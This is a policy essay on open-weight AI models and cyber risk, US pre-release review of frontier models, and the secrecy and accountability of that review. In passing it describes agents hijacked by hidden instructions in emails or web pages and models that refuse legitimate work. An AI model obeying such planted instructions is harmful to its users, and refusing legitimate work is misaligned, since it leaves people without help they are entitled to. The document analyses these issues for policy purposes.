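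Opponents of restrictions reply that the marginal risk is often small. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models are already on computers all over the world. If an American developer published a model slightly worse than GLM-5.3, a criminal would gain almost nothing, and a ban on American releases would leave the Chinese models available. This is a strong argument for allowing models at or below the level of the best existing open ones. It is much weaker for a model far above that level, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over UK AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. Officials should therefore compare an open release with the best model people can already download.

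Open models are also useful to defenders, including those whom Anthropic and OpenAI haven't admitted. Axios reports that Graphistry, a security company, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier cyber work. UK AISI notes that an organisation can run such a model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. A hospital, for example, can search its own systems for flaws without showing them to anyone else.

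Open models can also be much cheaper to use for hacking than restricted ones. Mediafax describes a test in which Vals, an evaluation company, had models try to break into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 or $3 with DeepSeek. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, thinks these prices give defenders a strong incentive to use open models. Criminals have the same incentive, since the lower price lets them afford many more failed attempts.

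Competition from open models also affects what closed developers can charge. R&D World reported that by June DeepSeek had cut the price of V4-Pro to about $0.87 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. V4-Pro was weaker, but customers may not need a better model for routine work.

The clearest benefit of open models is independent research. Epoch AI didn't need permission to test Firefox's security with GLM-5.3, and its work led Mozilla to fix a serious flaw. With a restricted model, the researchers would first have had to be admitted to its access programme. Some safety research also requires examining the weights themselves, which hosted access doesn't allow. UK AISI has a team that does such work.

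Lambert (2026), a prominent defender of open models, tries to test the warnings against events in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He recalls arguing in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that little had visibly changed in the month after people could download it. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also rightly noted, about the Firefox experiment, that an attacker with a working exploit still has to get victims to visit the malicious page and then make use of what the attack steals.

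His comparison has two weaknesses. First, GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Second, Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when Z.ai released the weights in late August, and Mozilla had fixed its 271 vulnerabilities in the first month. An open release in April would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders, so a quiet September could be a sign that the head start worked.

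The October disclosures don't settle the argument either, because a large number of them can mean that defenders are finding flaws faster. Lambert interprets the strain on security teams partly this way. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that began soon after GLM-5.3's release, but the timing alone doesn't show which models the attackers used.

On this evidence, a delay is easier to defend than a ban. A developer whose model is well ahead of existing open ones could offer it to defenders first and publish the weights once software makers have fixed the most serious flaws it finds. The public would eventually get the benefits of open weights for research and competition. An American rule couldn't make Chinese developers do the same, though Z.ai waited two weeks without such a rule. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, officials should end the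 delay, because it would no longer protect anyone.

### Customers, allies and foreign competitors

A common objection to American restrictions is that they send customers to Chinese suppliers. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seems to be a good test of this. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 22 June, ten days after Anthropic withdrew its models and eight days before the government lifted the last restrictions. A programmer in Toronto who had lost access to Fable 5 could download a capable Chinese model and keep it permanently.

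How many customers switched is much less clear. corsummit (2026) called GLM-5.2 an "immediately relevant alternative" for developers locked out of Fable 5, and noted that it beat GPT-5.5 on a programming test at about a sixth of the cost, but gave no count of customers who switched. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still on sale, so customers could replace Fable 5 with another American model.

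CAISI records that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January to $65 billion on 17 July. Some of that rise might reflect investors' hopes that Z.ai would win Anthropic's customers, but the company had also released three new models in that time, and its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. That revenue was still only $105 million in 2025. Anthropic took in about 160 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the quarter right after the shutdown. Anthropic could have lost some customers while growing that fast, but its customers did not leave en masse.

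Chinese open models have become more attractive for reasons unrelated to American policy. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the previous two months had been a breakout period for open AI. They judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone had done valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model in early 2025. In the summer of 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha quickly became popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai later confirmed it was GLM-5.3 Flash. Because users hadn't been told who made the model, they can't have chosen it as a protest against Washington, and were presumably attracted by its quality and price.

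Restrictions may even slow some foreign competitors, because a Chinese developer can't distil an American model that it isn't allowed to use. This might help explain why Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by so much on hard hacking tasks, although a shortage of chips or less interest in hacking could also explain it.

The shutdown's effect on allies is poorly documented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's first letter made no exception for friendly countries. Staff at UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, would have needed a licence like other foreigners. The order was still in force on 17 June, when Lutnick and Trump were at the G7 summit in France. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were concerned about how ready the government was to intervene.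 Such concern may not lead to cancelled contracts, but an absence of cancellations would also be weak evidence, because 18 days is too short for a ministry or a large bank to replace a supplier. Contract renewals over the following year would be better evidence, as would changes in American and Chinese models' shares of use within the same countries.

The opposing claim is that trusted security helps American companies sell. Some buyers do make security a condition of purchase. US agencies and several states, including New York and Texas, have restricted DeepSeek's models, and Anthropic's federal accreditation let it make sales to agencies that unaccredited rivals couldn't. Developers have also turned defensive work into a business. The software blogger jyn, who praised Glasswing and Daybreak, noted that both became paid products after their initial funding.

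Different kinds of security benefit different people. When a model refuses to help a criminal, it mostly protects strangers, and paying customers may notice only that it sometimes refuses legitimate work too. Customers benefit directly when a model resists hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page make an agent work for somebody else. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had weak safeguards against criminal use but was potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open models it had tested. Z.ai could therefore become more competitive on the security that customers pay for while its models remain just as useful to criminals. Governments can't count on the market to supply safeguards that mainly protect people other than the customer.

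Customers also need to know that a model will remain available. UK AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, since a provider can't change or withdraw a copy that a customer already has. After June, a foreign customer of an American developer has to consider what the Commerce Department might do as well as whether the developer is competent. Clear rules with advance notice would reduce that worry, at least outside real emergencies. Without them, a careful bank in Frankfurt might keep the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on its own servers as a backup while still paying Anthropic. The download would count towards Chinese adoption even though Anthropic hadn't yet lost the sale.

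## Secrecy, capture and accountability

Around 1 August 2026, the US government finished its rules for reviewing frontier models before release, but it has shown them only to selected companies. Everyone else has to trust that officials apply the rules competently and fairly.

A body with power over frontier models can fail in several ways. If developers capture it, it serves them instead of the public. A president or minister can turn it against a company he dislikes. Its staff can make an honest mistake that nobody outside can detect. A safeguard against one failure can make another more likely. For example, close White House control might stop testers from growing too friendly with developers, but it would make political misuse easier.

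### Evidence of each failure

An investigator looking for capture would want records of who met whom, drafts that show how a rule or finding changed afterwards, and the past and later employers of the officials involved. Rasser thinks the June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already fits the definition of capture. Amazon's researchers reportedly found the jailbreak, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and the shutdown order followed within about 24 hours. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, but Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and could lose money from a shutdown. Amazon may well have acted in good faith, but its private warning led to an order against another company, and officials published no finding that anyone had checked the warning.

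Signs of political misuse include officials treating similar companies differently and repeatedly changing their reasons. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but officials responded to it very differently, and asks whether they would have issued the same order after a similar call about GPT-5.5. Nobody has reported such a call, so the comparison raises a suspicion without confirming it. Officials could have tested the suspicion by trying the same technique on both models and scoring the results the same way. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Rita Lin had access to officials' posts, emails and memoranda when she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The lawsuit over the June order ended before any judge saw the equivalent records.

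Honest errors leave no suspicious meetings or hostile posts behind, so finding them means repeating the work. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models. If a second team uses its own methods and makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, the two teams together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second team reruns the first team's benchmark, it will probably miss most of the same models, leaving the combined rate close to 20%. Outsiders can also allow for errors that testers disclose, such as UK AISI's misconfigured router. If NSA testers made the same mistake on a classified benchmark, only people with the right clearances could notice it.

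### What officials withheld in 2026

On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed that the review framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to an Axios report quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed a handful of technology companies that week and told them the text would stay private.

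Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the framework, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal basis for the scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had made in the case in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that officials had to supply. The index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national-security grounds. That exemption applies only to properly classified documents, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless somebody classified the framework later.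 Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

The government has therefore confirmed in writing that the framework exists and that it won't release the document. The number of organisations with early access is less certain. In August De Mooy put it at roughly 100, with no published criteria for choosing them. The index records 28 messages from officials to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September naming partners the officials had cleared, but not the number of partners. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that the developers had submitted. If so, a hospital that isn't already a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic may have no obvious way to get onto the list.

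In May, the Commerce Department removed the announcement of CAISI's newest testing agreements from its website without explanation, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June, citing anonymous sources, that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cites a stock-market value from 17 July, so the halt wasn't total. But the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then the framework had been finished for three months, so the reason officials gave in June no longer explained much of the silence.

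### What has to be secret

Some secrecy is necessary. A developer that had the test questions could train its model on them, and criminals could use working attack code or a list of unpatched flaws. Officials also have to protect developers' trade secrets and intelligence about foreign attackers.

Another reason, according to Semafor, is that early access gives the US government a head start in using new models for its own cyber operations, which it would want to keep private. But an agency that hopes to exploit a software flaw has less reason to get it fixed. The US government has faced this conflict before, with flaws that its own agencies discovered. In 2017 the White House published the charter of the process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. It lists the participating agencies and the factors they weigh, but decisions about individual flaws can stay secret.

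Officials could publish who decides the outcome of model reviews, which kinds of ability matter, how long a review can take, which law applies and how many reviews ended in a restriction, all without helping an attacker. Naming trusted partners is harder, because a full list might show criminals which banks and hospitals lack the best defensive tools. However, Anthropic and its partners publicised many of the names in Project Glasswing, and publishing the criteria for choosing partners carries no such risk.

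Export rules for encryption and computer hardware have combined public thresholds with secret assessments for decades. The American rules cover products that use ordinary secret-key encryption with a key longer than 56 bits, though there are many exceptions. For advanced chips, one of the thresholds is a total processing performance of 4,800. An engineer can calculate from Nvidia's published figures that an H100 scores more than three times that. Engineers can apply both thresholds without knowing how intelligence agencies break codes or what they think China would do with the chips.

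Publishing thresholds also helps companies design around them. After BIS restricted advanced chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay just within the limits, and BIS rewrote the rule a year later. A developer that knew a benchmark's questions might similarly tune a model to score just below the threshold.

Encryption is also an imperfect comparison because engineers choose a key's length, but developers learn how well a model can hack only after training it. De Mooy therefore suggests supplementing the classified tests with a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that officials could update.

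### Five questions for the framework

De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. Suppose a company with 60 employees has trained a strong model and wasn't invited to the August briefing.

Under the published order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and advanced cyber abilities count toward that decision. The order doesn't specify how strong those abilities must be or what evidence he needs. According to a Politico report cited by Semafor, the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers, but "top" could mean the best three models or the best thirty.

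The order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before trusted partners receive it, but doesn't specify what could extend that period. De Mooy would let the developer release the model at the deadline unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Each review would have to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons for each decision.

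The company would then ask who gets early access and how it could recommend a customer of its own. No published document answers this.

De Mooy calls for companies under a restriction to receive notice, a written explanation with only narrow redactions, a way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. In June, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with a letter that gave no details of the danger. The EU offers developers more protection. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply, and the EU's highest court can cancel or reduce the fine.

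In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to decide quickly, go to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof there. Whether this precedent applies to AI models depends partly on how far releasing one counts as speech, which is unsettled. But Congress could write the same protections into a statute without waiting for an answer.

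Finally, De Mooy asks what the public will learn and when. She wants the government to release yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, report to Congress, and give prompt notice of any restriction. Officials who failed to report would have to tell Congress or an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The government has not promised the public any of this.

The public record therefore partly answers the first two questions and doesn't answer the other three. The unpublished framework may address all five, but that would help only those who have read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that these are mainly the big companies, since officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with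 foreign governments. This matters to UK AISI, which depends on such sharing.

A developer that hasn't seen the voluntary programme's terms can't sensibly decide whether to join, and the Commerce Department's export powers make walking away risky. Both problems weaken an argument officials could make, that a voluntary programme needs less procedure than a licence because a developer can walk away. Critics on the right are also unconvinced, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who described the framework to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

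### Influence from companies to the state

Officials and developers influence each other. CAISI can't test a hosted model before release unless the developer provides it, and the government recruits from the companies it oversees. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. In April the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A government that refused to hire from leading developers would exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, but if it hires them, it needs rules about their shares, their dealings with former colleagues and their next jobs.

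Burns's removal looks more like political control than capture, since some officials linked it to the White House's quarrel with Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI has told administration officials that CAISI is important and should keep its powers. OpenAI may want a weak examiner that can't block its releases, or it may prefer skilled civilian testers to an intelligence agency. The public record doesn't show which motive matters more.

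Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2025) that the technology industry increasingly acts as a co-regulator of AI in both the United States and China. Technology companies supply AI systems, control access to them and profit from them, so central and local governments both need their cooperation. They can also influence officials at both levels by exploiting local protectionism and differences between local rules. One of his examples from China is the role of private companies in automating the courts. Wu calls the resulting relationship between central governments, local governments and industry "techno-federalism." He rejects the common description of the American-Chinese AI race as simply democracy against autocracy, because it overlooks how much private companies shape the rules in both countries.

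Several American developments in 2026 support him. California lets developers write their own safety frameworks, and the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to coordinate through their own industry group. The lists of trusted partners appear to begin with developers' customers. But the Commerce Department also took two of Anthropic's models offline in one evening, so an American co-regulator can lose badly to officials willing to use their strongest powers. Sharing the work with companies only becomes capture if officials can no longer check what the companies tell them, or overrule them when the public interest requires it.

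CAISI's weakness makes that more likely. Its staff seem to have tested the model at the centre of the June dispute days before the shutdown, but Transformer found little sign that their results affected the decision. In their published safety reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable, the developers credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but outsiders can't tell while it isn't publishing its findings.

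### Four designs for review

Trump's order puts an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models need review. The other designs in the table would give more of the work to civilian or outside experts.

| Design | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Appeal | Reports to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-led review | Strong on cyber attack and foreign threats | Doesn't need developers' money, but answers to the president and has its own uses for the models | Up to 30 days | None published | None published |
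| CAISI reviews and BIS enforces (Atlantic Council) | Broader, but CAISI is very small | Public criteria, but CAISI's leaders serve at the commerce secretary's pleasure | Emergency orders expire after 30 days | Yes | Within 48 hours |
| New statutory agency (Rasser) | CAISI's staff, plus people on loan from the NSA and national laboratories | Fixed terms, public funding and conflict-of-interest rules | 72 hours in an emergency, otherwise 30 days | Courts | Published findings and outside audits |
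| NSA-led review with outside assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | Strong, from defence research centres | Separate from developers but not from the Pentagon | Slower than the NSA alone | No change | No change |

The NSA is well suited to secret tests of cyber ability, and Congress's intelligence committees can question it in private. But the agency's interest in offensive operations and its habit of secrecy make it a poor choice for explaining decisions to the public. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts the NSA's role with drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, where agencies use some mixture of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can eventually examine.

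The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that CAISI conduct the reviews and that BIS be allowed to restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI supports it. This would separate judging the evidence from imposing the penalty. But companies may stop volunteering information to CAISI if that information can lead to a shutdown, so the Atlantic Council argues that the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on voluntary disclosures.

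CAISI would need far more money for this. With a $10 million budget, it might run out of time on some models and clear others after a superficial review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point about a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations that could not block a release. Such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with them.

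Rasser proposes building a new agency around CAISI, with a budget of about $100 million a year. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and several accredited evaluators would compete for the work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review the agency before Congress decided whether to renew it. Congress would fund the agency, rather than industry through fees, so the agency wouldn't lose income by displeasing a developer.

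His agency could also choose among remedies. It might require a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. If the danger of misuse rose moderately, it could limit access and require better records of what users do. It would impose temporary restrictions if a model had high-risk abilities and users could get around its safeguards, and would issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, a repair and closer monitoring would have been enough.

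This is the most complete design, but fixed terms may protect the agency's leaders less than Rasser hopes. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, even though federal law limited the reasons for firing them. Published findings and court review may be more reliable, because they would expose or reverse a bad decision even after a president had replaced the officials responsible.

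The Federation of American Scientists proposes changes that wouldn't need a new agency. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, would assess the evaluations, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers, which makes them a useful check on error and capture. They would be a weaker check on political misuse, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. Anthropic might reasonably doubt their independence while it is fighting the department in court.

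The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company that runs water systems could then check whether it qualified, and complain if officials admitted a similar company but left it out. This is the easiest reform in the table because officials could publish the criteria without revealing any test or customer.

### Acting quickly

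The usual objection to notice, reasons and appeals is that they take too long. If a jailbroken model is helping attackers shut down hospitals, officials can't wait a month for a report. They could instead be allowed to issue a temporary order immediately and justify it afterwards.

An invented example shows when officials should act before investigating fully. Suppose shutting a model down costs its developer and customers $30 million a day, and officials think there is a 40% chance that a warning about it is true. If the warning is true, leaving the model on causes $100 million of damage a day. A three-day shutdown would cost $90 million and avoid an expected $120 million of damage (0.4 × 100 × 3), so they should order it at once. If the chance were 20%, the shutdown would avoid only $60 million of expected damage, and they should leave the model on while they investigate. If they shut it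 down and tests on the third day show that the warning was false, keeping the model off for the rest of a 30-day order would waste another $810 million. In a case like this, a quick review after the order is worth far more than a long one before it.

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for an emergency review because the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had already run on the model. The agency could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless it confirmed the danger independently and gave written reasons within 30 days. But because the review comes before the order, no order would be in force for up to three days, when the danger is most urgent. A provisional order lasting only until the review ended would cover that period.

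The Atlantic Council would require officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before any suspension and send it to four congressional committees within 48 hours. Read strictly, that standard would prevent officials from acting on a convincing warning until somebody had been hurt. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk avoids this problem. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit also wouldn't have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. Its notice and appeal requirements would have helped more, because members of Congress could have seen the evidence in the first week and Anthropic could have contested it.

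Both designs mainly constrain formal orders. If officials had to give reasons for orders but not for informal requests, they would have a strong incentive to make requests instead. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the settlement that ended the June shutdown was also private. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, but other developers received no guidance about what they would have to promise. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or restrict a model, along with its reason and end date, and to send the record to the relevant committees within a few days. This would hardly delay urgent requests, and it would let investigators compare how officials treated different companies.
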